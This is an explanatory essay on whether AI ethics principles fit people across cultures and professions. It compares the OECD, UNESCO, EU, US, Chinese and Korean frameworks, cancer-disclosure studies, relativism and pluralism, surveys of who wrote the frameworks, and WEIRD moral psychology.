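# Culturally responsive global AI ethics: can principles for AI fit the views of people across countries and professions?

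## What does it mean for AI ethics to respond to culture?

An AI ethics framework is a published document that states principles for how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations, companies and professional bodies have issued such frameworks. A principle is a general requirement, such as fairness, privacy or transparency, and usually leaves the details to whoever applies it. Most frameworks were drafted in a few rich jurisdictions, but AI systems now affect people almost everywhere. AI ethics is culturally responsive when it is shaped by evidence of how people in different cultures think, rather than by one culture's assumptions.

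The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has one of the best-known frameworks, a Recommendation on AI with five principles and five recommendations for national policy. Under the third principle, set out in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the people and firms behind an AI system should give enough information for others to know when they are dealing with AI, understand roughly what it can and cannot do, and challenge a result that harms them. Where "feasible and useful", they should also explain the data and logic behind a result, "to enable those affected by an AI system to understand the output". The explanation may be fuller for an important decision than for a trivial one, and it generally need not include source code. The wording also doesn't specify who counts as "affected" when the output concerns a sick woman whose children are arranging her care.

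Frameworks for a single field can be more specific. ITU (2022), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, endorsed six principles for AI in health, the first of which is to protect human autonomy. The World Health Organization has a principle of the same name, reproduced by the Asian Development Bank, under which patients "must give valid informed consent", with no mention of their families.

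### Culture, country and profession

A culture is the set of norms, values and habits of thought that a group shares and passes on. Scholars have never agreed on one definition, and Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, cite a 1952 count of 164. Most definitions, though, describe something fairly stable that a population has in common. People who share a culture can still disagree. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, a review of more than 800 scholarly works on the social effects of AI and related technologies, give the example of American disputes over immigration and healthcare. They also warn against the "trait list", the habit of saying that the Chinese believe one thing and the Americans another.

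Researchers who want to compare cultures tend to compare countries. This is reasonable because schools, laws and media mostly stop at the border, and for most of history so did most people. But it only works if people within a country resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Taras and colleagues tested this by pooling 558 studies that had used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's four cultural values, which include individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power). They found that 16 to 21% of the total variation lay between countries. That share would be 100% if everyone in a country gave the same answer and every country's answer was different, and zero if each country contained the same mix of answers.

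Even that probably overstates the country's share. The pooled data were averages for whole samples, which hide the differences between individuals, and an earlier re-analysis of Hofstede's data put the country's share at only 1 to 7%. National averages can still differ reliably, but a person's nationality is a weak guide to their values.

Profession is the other common stand-in for culture. Taras and colleagues sorted people into only seven occupational groups, against 32 countries and regions, which gave country an advantage in explaining variation. Occupation still accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, far more than country did. For another of Hofstede's values, which he called masculinity, occupation accounted for 12.8% and country for 18.5%. But the seven groups were workers, clerks, professionals, middle managers, top managers, students and graduate students. These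 reflect rank more than profession, so they give little idea of how a nurse's values differ from a software engineer's.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a large public hospital, in any country, buys an AI system that uses patients' records to predict who will develop a serious illness. Before turning it on, the managers must decide whether the patient alone or the family consents to the use of the records, and who should be told the result. These may be different people, as when a patient signs the consent form but the hospital calls her eldest son with the prediction.

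Real hospitals face a similar choice over cancer diagnoses. The parallel is loose because a diagnosis is more certain than a prediction, but researchers have studied this choice closely. In China, the family often learns of the diagnosis before the patient does. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, interviewed 41 relatives of patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu province. One family had asked the doctor to call the cancer "just a lump". Another had deferred to the eldest uncle, who refused to let anyone tell the grandmother.

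Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work that makes it hard to say what the Chinese view of the matter is. In a pooled analysis, about 90% of Chinese patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of family members chose to conceal it. The size of this gap is approximate because patients and relatives did not all come from the same studies, and results varied widely between studies. Of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 70.5% favoured telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice.

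Views are mixed in other places too. In India, Ghoshal, Salins and colleagues (2019), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, questioned 250 cancer patients and 250 family caregivers at one hospital and found that the two groups differed significantly in what they wanted patients to hear. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, surveyed voters in a ward of Tokyo. Among those who wanted to hear their own diagnosis in full and without delay, 66.1% would still go along with a family member's decision. So one person can both want to know and accept the family's authority. Even where national averages differ, the view associated with one country may be held by only a minority in both. The review *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a comparison of cancer doctors in which 16.3% in Japan and 6.9%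 in the United States would leave disclosure to the patient's family.

All of these are descriptive claims, claims about what people believe or do. "The hospital should tell the patient" is a normative claim, a claim about what people ought to do, and it doesn't follow from any percentage without a further premise. The 90% is a strong reason to tell patients if a person's own wish about her diagnosis should prevail, but it hardly matters if those who carry the burden of care should judge what a sick person can bear.

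### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

Universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for everyone, whatever their culture. A universalist can still accept different practices in different places, because what a principle requires may depend on the circumstances.

Cultural relativism is the view that what is right depends on the norms of a culture, so the same act in similar circumstances may be right in one society and wrong in another. A person can observe that cultures differ, and tolerate those differences, without being a relativist. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) distinguishes the view that there is no single true morality from the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality.

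Ethical pluralism is the view that shared values can have several sound interpretations or groundings, but that not everything is acceptable. In *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Ess (2020) explains one version using Aristotle's remark on the word "healthy". An apple is healthy because it produces health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health, so the word has different meanings that both refer to health. Ess interprets privacy in the same way, as one norm that people in Germany and the United States apply mainly to the individual and people in China and Thailand apply mainly to the family or group.

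Moral disagreement between cultures does not establish relativism, though many people infer it from such disagreement. Rachels (1999) illustrates this in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* with a story from Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what payment they would accept to eat their fathers' bodies. He then asked some Callatians, who ate their dead, what they would accept to burn them. Both groups were appalled. Their different beliefs do not imply that neither practice is really right or wrong, because one group may simply have been mistaken, as some people have been about the shape of the earth. Rachels adds that relativism might still be true, but this argument does not support it.

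Relativists have a stronger argument, which is that some moral disagreements would remain even if everyone had the facts and reasoned well. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), a person could accept this and still conclude something other than relativism, for instance that nobody can know moral truths.

Some apparent disagreements about values are also disagreements about facts. Rachels imagines a people who will not eat cows because they think a cow may be somebody's dead grandmother. They share our belief that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother, but disagree with us about what a cow is. Something similar may be happening in the cancer wards. One of the relatives in Jiangsu had kept a diagnosis from his wife and was terrified that the shock of hearing it would make her decline faster. He and a doctor who wants to tell her may both want her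 to live as long and as well as she can. They disagree about how bad news affects a sick person's body, which researchers could in principle test.

The three views imply different policies for the managers of the invented hospital, though none is detailed enough to produce a consent form. A universalist has to say which principle is universal. If the principle is that competent adults control their own records and hear their own results, the hospital should ask and tell the patient, even where local custom differs. If it is that the hospital must respect the patient's wishes, the hospital should talk to a patient's son when she asks it to, and many of the Tokyo respondents sound ready to make that request.

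A relativist who looks for the norm of the patient's culture will find several. Patients and their relatives have different norms, and staff have a professional code that they often ignore. *Disclosure of true medical information* (Siraj, Hens and Ali, 2024) reports that doctors at a public hospital in Dhaka, Bangladesh, commonly gave grave news to the family first, although the national code of conduct obliges them to inform patients. The relativist has to choose which group's norms count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this choice is itself a moral question. If the relativist follows the family's norm, it seems that a patient who protests must be in the wrong. The relativist can avoid this only by appealing to some deeper standard within the same culture.

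A pluralist may see individual consent and family consent as two ways of honouring the same norm, but also holds that some practices are unacceptable, and it is hard to decide which ones. For example, doctors in Dhaka often used vague terms when seriously ill patients asked about their prognosis. The pluralist has to decide whether this is a local form of informed consent or no informed consent at all. Ess leaves such cases to practical judgment and expects people to disagree about them, which seems honest but gives the managers no rule to follow.

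### Three senses of "fit"

People who argue about whether AI principles "fit" a society often mean different things by "fit". The most obvious meaning is that the people affected endorse the principle. Suppose the hospital adopts the rule that only the patient consents and hears the result. If its patients and relatives resemble those in the Chinese studies, most patients will approve and many relatives will not, so whether the rule fits depends on who answers the questionnaire. It also depends on the wording, because nearly everyone, including the uncle who keeps the result from the grandmother, would endorse "respect the patient".

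In a second sense, a principle fits if following it achieves its purpose in people's circumstances. This is easy to confuse with endorsement. Hagerty and Rubinov retell the case of a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs were causing an HIV-positive immigrant from Mexico to keep missing his small son's clinic appointments. The anthropologist found that the man was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work, so he may have missed the appointments despite agreeing with all of the clinic's advice.

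The patient-alone rule could fail in the same way. It requires a private conversation in which someone explains what a prediction is, how often it is wrong and what the patient can do about it, which may be hard to provide at the Dhaka hospital, where about 2,000 outpatients arrive each day. A patient who alone hears that she is likely to fall ill may also have to tell her family anyway before she can afford treatment. In Jiangsu, the relative who paid most of the grandmother's bills was among those against telling her. A family-first rule, by contrast, may run smoothly even if most patients reject it.

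In the third sense, which concerns procedure, a principle fits if the people who must live under it had a fair say in making it. *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) similarly calls for participation by people from different cultural backgrounds, rather than standards assumed to be universal from the outset. For the hospital, this means consulting the right people before deciding. If the managers invite "the families" and each family sends its senior member, they will hear very little from patients. People can also be left out unintentionally. Siraj and colleagues set out to interview patients in Dhaka but spoke only to men, because religious sensitivities kept their male interviewers out of the women's wards.

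Having a fair say in a rule is different from endorsing it. If patients, relatives and nurses debate the rule and the relatives narrowly lose the vote, the relatives had a fair say in a rule they do not endorse. If the managers instead copy the World Health Organization's consent clause without asking anyone, patients may still endorse a rule they had no say in.

How much this matters depends on one's moral view. For a relativist, wide endorsement comes close to settling what is right, at least if it reflects the culture's basic norms. A universalist values endorsement mainly because people tend to follow rules they accept, and can still think a rule is wrong even if it passes all three tests. For example, patients, relatives and staff might agree, after a fair debate, on a system that runs smoothly but deceives every patient over seventy.

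## Who wrote the existing AI ethics frameworks, and do they agree?

In the late 2010s, companies, ministries and professional bodies published AI ethics frameworks so quickly that researchers began to count them. The counts are old now, but people still rely on them to claim that a few rich countries wrote nearly all the frameworks and that the frameworks mostly agree. If everyone accepts the same principles, it might seem to matter little that so few countries wrote them.

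### Two early counts

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. They took 27 from four web pages that listed such documents and found another 28 through Google. They searched for six English phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and went through up to 200 results for each, using private browsing mode so that their search histories would not affect the results. They found 17 more in the references of documents they already had, and added 12 recent ones before closing the list on 23 April 2019. They included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

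The United States and Britain together produced 34 of the 84 documents. EU institutions and organisations in other member states produced 19, and Japan produced four. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates produced one each. No African or South American country produced any, except through international bodies. Four organisations, the AI Now Institute, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, wrote nine of the American documents.

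*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) gathered 200 documents from existing inventories, supplemented by search engine results. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, the documents dated from 2014 to 2022 and covered five languages, though the preprint gives the number of languages as four in one place and six in another. About a third of the documents came from North America, slightly fewer from Western Europe and about a ninth from Asia. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied fewer than one in twenty. The team sorted the contents into 17 recurring principles. Most documents included privacy, transparency and accountability, while very few included truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights.

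Guidelines for AI in healthcare have similar origins. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* compares eight of them, two from intergovernmental organisations and six from Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### What the searches could miss

Searching in only a few languages can exaggerate the imbalance. The 2019 count accepted documents in Greek but not in Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Portuguese, Hindi or Russian, so it missed any ministry that published its principles only in Spanish, for example. Japan's four documents must have been included through versions in a European language, and one has "unofficial translation" in its title. Following references adds to the bias, because people who write in English tend to cite other texts in English.

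China does not appear in the 2019 list, partly because the Beijing AI Principles and China's national governance principles both came out within two months of the list's closing. But the list's language criteria would have excluded a document available only in Chinese, whatever year it came out.

Searching in English may also exaggerate how much the frameworks agree. A government that translates its principles into English usually wants foreigners to read them, so it has some reason to use the vocabulary they expect. Texts meant only for readers at home might differ more, but a search in English is likely to miss them, so neither count can rule out this bias.

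Corrêa and colleagues worked in Brazil and could read Portuguese and Spanish, but they still found very little from South America, which is decent evidence that the gap there was real. It is much weaker evidence about countries that publish in Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team conceded that its "language bias" had left out relevant perspectives. A better search would probably narrow the gap between rich and poor countries without closing it.

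Even a perfect search would leave a further ambiguity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that existing surveys of AI rules more generally do not record when a country was checked and found to have no rule, so a country that considered a rule and decided against it looks the same as one that nobody examined.

### A wider group of authors

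UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, tried to involve more of the world. In November 2019, its member states asked for a global text on AI ethics. In March 2020, its Director-General appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who finished a first draft by May. UNESCO then held regional meetings and an online consultation, which drew more than 800 responses.

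Governments took over in 2021, when 102 member states negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in April and June, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Between the two sessions, experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The United States was not a member at the time and attended as an observer. All 193 member states adopted the text that November, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, so about ninety adopted it without having attended the negotiations.

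The result, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Its preamble acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate", then warns about "neglecting local knowledge, cultural pluralism", closely following the wording of a sentence in Jobin and colleagues' paper. So the 2019 count had some influence on the document meant to correct the imbalance.

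Regional organisations have written frameworks too. In 2024, the African Union published a continental AI strategy, and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, issued a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who regard national and regional strategies as the most feasible way to counter the neglect of poorer countries' priorities.

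South Korea, which had one document in the 2019 count, announced national principles in August 2026. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) lists three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The government offers them as a common reference for companies, public agencies and users, and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

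Newer counts confirm that the field has widened, although they measure different things. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) covers 734 AI policy initiatives across 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. It includes many kinds of policy instrument, so its total does not form a trend with the earlier counts of 84 and 200. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) examines 135 countries and finds that 73 have a national AI policy or an equivalent. The index also tracks which topics each country's frameworks cover. It records 306 cases of a country covering a new topic since the first edition, of which 203 were in the Global South, its term for developing economies. That share is high partly because most of the world's countries are developing economies.

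Poorer countries are also still absent from some important negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and the other six were rich. None were from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. A government's participation doesn't guarantee anyone else a say, either. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, only 36 of the 135 countries have a working mechanism for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance.

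### Does it matter who wrote them?

The argument from under-representation has five steps.

1. People in a few rich countries wrote most of the frameworks.
2. People elsewhere live in different circumstances and may hold different values.
3. Authors notice the problems they know, so their frameworks leave out concerns that matter elsewhere.
4. Principles with such gaps work badly, or win little support, in the places whose concerns are missing.
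5. People who had no part in writing a framework have less reason to accept its authority.

The counts support the claim about authorship, subject to the caveat about language. Circumstances clearly differ between a well-staffed clinic and the crowded hospital in Dhaka. Survey researchers have tried to find out whether values differ as much.

The claim about missing concerns is harder to test, but the UNESCO text allows a rough comparison. Only six of the 84 documents in the 2019 count mentioned solidarity, mostly in connection with jobs. The UNESCO text, which had a wider group of authors, extends fairness to relations between countries. Under its fairness principle, the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" toward the least advanced, so that the latter share in the benefits of AI and in its development. The text also calls for equity between rural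 and urban areas and for services in local languages.

This is suggestive, but UNESCO has a mandate for culture and education and might have written something similar with fewer countries involved. Some omissions also probably have little to do with who helped write the frameworks. Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that few frameworks dealt with sustainability. Seven years later, after a large expansion in the Global South, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* still calls AI's environmental footprint a blind spot.

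The evidence that the principles fit poorly is even weaker. The index recorded signs of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in Global South countries. Poorly fitting principles could explain the gap, but so could a shortage of money and trained officials, and these figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

One objection to this argument is that a principle's origin does not show it to be wrong. If a hospital ought to protect its patients' records, it ought to do so whether the principle was first written in Geneva or in Nairobi. Rejecting a principle because of who wrote it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

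The objection is correct that a principle isn't false for Africans just because Europeans wrote it. But the argument above need not reach that conclusion. Authorship can be evidence of what a list leaves out, even when everything on the list is sound. The patients in the Dhaka interviews were all men, which doesn't make what they said less true, but it would be rash to assume that women would have had nothing to add. The remedy is to ask the people who were missing, and they may say the list is fine.

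The objection doesn't answer the point about authority either, because that point never depended on the principles being wrong. How much authority matters depends on what the framework is for. A voluntary framework that a ministry is free to ignore hardly needs the consent of the governed, but it needs much more consent if it becomes a condition of buying software or receiving aid. The charge of imposing Western norms is strongest in those cases.

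### Do the frameworks agree anyway?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that they list much the same principles. In the 2019 count of 84 documents, five principles each appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice or fairness (68), avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. Later frameworks from other regions also look similar. South Korea's seven principles match the seven in the ASEAN guide almost one for one.

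Part of this agreement comes from how researchers group terms. Jobin and colleagues attached thousands of labels to passages in the documents and grouped those about ethics into eleven principles. "Justice and fairness" included equality, diversity, accessibility, non-discrimination and the right to challenge a decision. A company that promised to make its product accessible to blind users and a government that promised redress for wrongful decisions would both count toward fairness. Any survey of this size has to group terms somehow, and the researchers were open about the differences this hid. They found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out. In a later report for the Council of Europe (2020), Ienca and Vayena again found agreement on generic principles and sharp differences beyond that.

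The frameworks also borrow from one another. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's, and UNESCO's experts drew on texts from the OECD, the European Union, professional bodies and companies. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* finds the same habit in Chinese academic writing. Of 110 publications that referred to ethical guidelines, more than half cited European ones and only 28 cited the Chinese government's. (Another 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.)

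A government may copy a principle because its officials read it and agreed with it. But if fifty frameworks are based on a handful of earlier ones, their agreement is much weaker evidence that people everywhere would have reached the same conclusions on their own.

An extreme case comes from *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, in which Hine and Floridi (2022) compared American and Chinese government policies on AI. Using text-matching software, they found more than 400 substantial overlaps between Chinese local plans and a 2017 national action plan. Many were stock phrases, but some local governments had copied whole passages, and Hine and Floridi suspect that the plans were partly meant to show loyalty to the Party. Counting the documents that agree would therefore overstate the consensus among Chinese cities.

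Agreement is also easy when it commits nobody to anything. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* classes 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks as non-binding. At UNESCO, Russia had the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the text that governments then adopted. In Seoul, an industry official told Lee that the new Korean principles are "things that we obviously need to do anyway". That could mean the principles are so widely shared that they need no enforcement, that they require too little to change what a company does, or both.

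### What "privacy" and "fairness" mean in different texts

A better test of agreement is to compare what the texts ask for under a single word. On privacy, the texts from Brussels, Washington and Beijing are closer than their reputations suggest. An expert group appointed by the European Commission called privacy "a fundamental right particularly affected by AI systems" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) told Americans they should have "agency over how data about you is used". China's national governance principles of 2019 called for protecting the individual's right to know and right to choose, and for ways to give and withdraw permission. That wording is about individuals, so it gives little support to Ess's account, in which people in China apply privacy mainly to the family or group.

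The EU, US and Chinese texts use similar words about protecting personal information, but the help available to a patient whose records are lost or leaked differs greatly. In the EU, a person can go to court to enforce a fundamental right, including against a government. The White House described its Blueprint as non-binding and said that it was not government policy. The Chinese principle prohibits the theft and leaking of personal information but contains no remedy against a public authority.

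UNESCO's negotiators agreed to recognise privacy as a right, although they dropped the language of rights for access to information. They disagreed about how to define privacy. Britain and Singapore put on record that they would have preferred the formula in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which nobody may suffer "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence". That formula protects a person from intrusion. The wording that UNESCO adopted also covers how organisations collect, share, archive and delete data, so it applies even to a hospital that holds its patients' records legitimately. South Korea's version is narrower in another way. Under it, organisations should process personal information only for specified purposes and only as far as necessary.

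The word "fairness" has a wider range of meanings. The American Blueprint treats it mainly as protection from discrimination, which it defines as unjustified differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. The European guidelines include this and add an "equal and just distribution of both benefits and costs", as well as the ability to contest a decision. The Chinese principle covers equal opportunity and removing prejudice from data, algorithms and products as far as possible. The UNESCO text also applies fairness to the gap between rich and poor countries. The Korean principle concerns fair treatment and participation in developing and using AI.

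Suppose the invented hospital tests its system and finds that it predicts illness equally well for men and women and for every ethnic group. The system would then largely meet the Blueprint's definition of fairness. Under the European guidelines, the managers would also have to let patients contest predictions. Under UNESCO's principle, someone would also have to ask why the system runs in the capital and not in the district clinics.

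Published principles rarely contradict each other outright. Some differences appear only when the texts are compared heading by heading, because they place the same topic under different principles. The Blueprint covers appeals under a separate principle on human alternatives to automated decisions, and the Chinese text covers regional inequality under a separate principle on inclusion and sharing. Most of the other differences are omissions, where one text includes a provision that another lacks.

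Disagreements are more common in the record of the negotiations. UNESCO reports that Iran and Russia wanted to remove a reference to the "precedence of human rights", and that other states refused. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" because not all countries recognise the concept. The principle of transparency requires organisations to tell people when an algorithm has helped to decide something about them, and Iran wanted organisations to tell states as well. Singapore worried that sharing code and datasets, which one passage included to support transparency, could violate privacy. The final text presents one set of principles, but several governments that accepted it recorded that they disliked parts of it or understood them differently.

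Meanings also vary within a country. Documents from the Obama administration called for AI "by and for diverse populations", but Hine and Floridi found that the Trump administration's documents soon afterwards put much more weight on American leadership and "American values". Documents from Congress in the same years paid more attention to ethics than a presidential order did. Hine and Floridi also judged the Chinese national documents to be more consistent in focus, because seven prominent words recurred in at least three-quarters of them, while no word recurred that often in the American ones. But they had 16 American documents, from three administrations, and apparently only four Chinese national ones, and a word can much more easily appear in three documents out of four than in twelve out of sixteen.

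Some of the sharpest differences are between types of organisation. In the 2019 count, private companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias. They tended to propose technical fixes, while data protection offices preferred audits. Public bodies were more concerned with jobs. Software firms in Bangalore and Seattle may be closer to each other in what they mean by "fairness" than to their own countries' labour ministries, but nobody has sorted the documents in a way that would show this.

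### How much agreement is real

Nearly all these texts share a common core. They ask those who run an AI system to use personal data for a legitimate purpose, to keep the system from disadvantaging people without good reason, and to tell people something about how it affects them. Few, if any, governments openly reject these principles, and much practical work can start from them. At UNESCO, rival governments argued over the wording for weeks and still kept the substance, which is better evidence of agreement than any number of corporate web pages that use the same words.

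The agreement ends when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example that developers may need many more records from a group to make a system fair to it, but must let people refuse to share their data to respect privacy. If women in remote villages are missing from the invented hospital's records, its predictions for them will be poor. The managers can improve those predictions only by collecting information that some of the women may prefer to keep private. UNESCO's text calls for a "contextual assessment" of such tensions, within the limits of human rights, but two hospitals could follow that instruction faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

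The frameworks give the managers a little more help on consent. Under UNESCO's privacy principle, the patient has rights over data about her, and the hospital needs a valid legal basis for using the data, such as her informed consent. This suggests that consent should come from the patient rather than her family, at least for the use of her records. The principle does not cover what the managers should do when her eldest son calls to ask what the system predicted.

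## Why start from moral and cultural psychology?

Rockwell Clancy and Qin Zhu, who study engineering ethics at Virginia Tech in the United States, would find out how patients, relatives, nurses and engineers in different places judge a call like the eldest son's, and what they do about it, before drafting a rule for it. They call this approach "culturally responsive" and "psychologically realist". The second term means it builds on evidence of how people make moral judgments, rather than on a theory of how they should.

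Clancy, Zhu and S. Majumdar applied the approach to global AI ethics in a talk given in Budapest and Virginia in autumn 2024, but no written version seems to be public. Clancy's CV from about the start of 2025 lists two grants, of $25,000 and $10,000, for comparing views of AI ethics across sectors and cultures, but no paper with results. The fullest statements of the argument are in two related fields. *Towards a Psychologically Realist, Culturally Responsive Approach to Engineering Ethics* (Clancy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses engineers in general, and a short position piece by Clancy, Bode and Zhu (2023) discusses AI weapons.

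The argument for starting from psychology is that principles drawn from theory or a professional code may not match what people outside the West care about, and may not change what anyone does. Engineering ethics began in the United States and developed in the West, much as AI ethics did, and people there are unusual by world standards in how they see themselves, how they think and what they regard as a moral matter. People everywhere also judge right and wrong largely by intuition, which culture shapes. Researchers should therefore measure people's moral views before recommending principles.

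The complaint that a code doesn't change conduct is separate from the complaint that it expresses only some people's values, and evidence for one does not support the other. A code could express everybody's values without changing anyone's conduct, or change conduct all over the world while expressing only American values.

Clancy and colleagues trace part of the problem to medical ethics, from which engineering ethics borrowed the idea of informed consent. Informed consent suits a doctor who faces one patient, but most engineers work on a small part of a large project and never meet the people it affects. This is true of the developers of the hospital's prediction system, though not of the nurse who answers the son's call, so the medical model may suit the people who use an AI system better than those who build it.

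They want psychology to supplement existing frameworks, not replace them. They also want data before anyone tries to be culturally sensitive, and for good reason, since the attempt easily produces caricature. For example, they write that an engineer who wants to know what people in China think about a technology cannot rely on "hackneyed appeals to 'Confucian values.'"

In *Global Engineering Ethics*, Clancy and Zhu (2022) describe a choice between universalist and particularist approaches, which the data should inform. Universalists look for principles that hold for engineers everywhere, and risk erasing real differences. Particularists adapt the content to each country, which can lead them to invent or exaggerate differences. Some of this dispute is about facts. For example, researchers could check the claim, made by some universalists, that engineering is already one global profession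 with shared standards.

### How unusual are WEIRD people?

The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010). They argued, as *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) summarises it, that most research findings come from a small part of the world's population that may not represent the rest. Few psychologists dispute this. In *The Neglected 95%* (2008), Jeffrey Arnett counted the participants in studies from leading American journals and found that 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's people.

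The stronger half of the thesis is that WEIRD people are outliers, so that findings about them are an especially poor guide to everyone else. Clancy and colleagues rely on this half. They describe three differences:

- **Self-concept.** WEIRD people tend to see themselves as independent individuals who happen to enter relationships, while people elsewhere tend to see their relationships as part of who they are.
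- **Style of thought.** WEIRD people tend to sort the world into fixed categories, and others pay more attention to how things relate. Asked which two of a panda, a monkey and a banana belong together, an analytic thinker picks the two animals and a holistic thinker picks the monkey and the banana.
- **Moral concerns.** WEIRD people think of ethics mainly as care and fairness. Others also include loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity.

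Clancy and colleagues report that the last difference also appears between political groups, with liberals having the narrower set of concerns and conservatives the broader one. A churchgoing conservative in Texas may therefore have more in common morally with a villager in India than with a liberal in Boston.

Critics have challenged the outlier claim. Sakshi Ghai, in *It's Time to Reimagine Sample Diversity and Retire the WEIRD Dichotomy* (2021), objects to dividing people into Western and non-Western, which puts a banker in Singapore and a herder in Kenya in the same group. Richard Klein and colleagues, in *Many Labs 2* (2018), repeated 28 psychology experiments with participants from 36 countries and territories and found little difference between the more and less WEIRD samples. But many participants were university students, so the comparison may have missed the largest differences.

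Even a favourite example of Henrich and his co-authors, the Müller-Lyer illusion, is in doubt. In this illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In old studies, Americans saw a strong illusion and some African foragers saw almost none, supposedly because Americans grow up among square corners. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone, in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025), argue that this explanation is almost certainly wrong, partly because animals that never lived among such corners see the illusion too.

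This criticism weakens one of Clancy and Zhu's premises but arguably strengthens their conclusion. The gap between WEIRD people and everyone else seems to be large for some traits and close to zero for others, so a designer can't assume a uniform difference, and someone has to measure the gap for each question.

### Intuition and conduct

The claim about intuition comes from psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene. They argue that most moral judgments come quickly, more like emotions than conclusions, and that reasoning often follows to justify them. Greene and colleagues (2009) tested this with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Participants found it worse to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path than to drop him there by opening a trapdoor with a switch. Both actions kill him to save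 the same five people, and few ethical theories treat the use of one's own muscles as morally important.

Bence Bago and a large international team, including Clancy, repeated these experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (2022). The aversion to personal force appeared in all three groups of countries, Eastern, Southern and Western. In Greene's study, force had mattered more when the death was a means of saving the five than when it was a side effect. The team confirmed this pattern in Western countries, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded. People's individualism or collectivism was not strongly associated with their judgments.

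So the study supports the premise that intuition matters, but gives much less support to the premise that culture shapes it. But it is a narrow test. People in two countries may equally dislike pushing the man and still differ in how many would accept it. The man on the footbridge is also a stranger to everyone involved, and culture may matter more when the case concerns a mother and her eldest son.

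The evidence that principles fail to guide conduct is mixed. Clancy and colleagues note that professional ethicists, who should be the best at moral reasoning, do not seem to behave better than other people. They also describe an experiment by Lawrence Ponemon (1993), in which participants took a test of ethical reasoning and then played a cooperation game. Those with low or high scores were the least likely to cooperate, and a later study reproduced the result. Skill at moral reasoning seems compatible with both good and bad behaviour, though a game is weak evidence of how people behave in their careers.

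Clancy, Bode and Zhu write that formal ethics guidelines and training for AI have had no effect on decisions in organisations, which goes further than the evidence. One of the two works they cite, Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), relies on an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018), who showed some software developers and students a professional code of ethics before asking them about hypothetical cases. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had not seen the code. This is a fair reason to doubt that publishing a code does much, but it is barely relevant to a rule that a hospital enforces.

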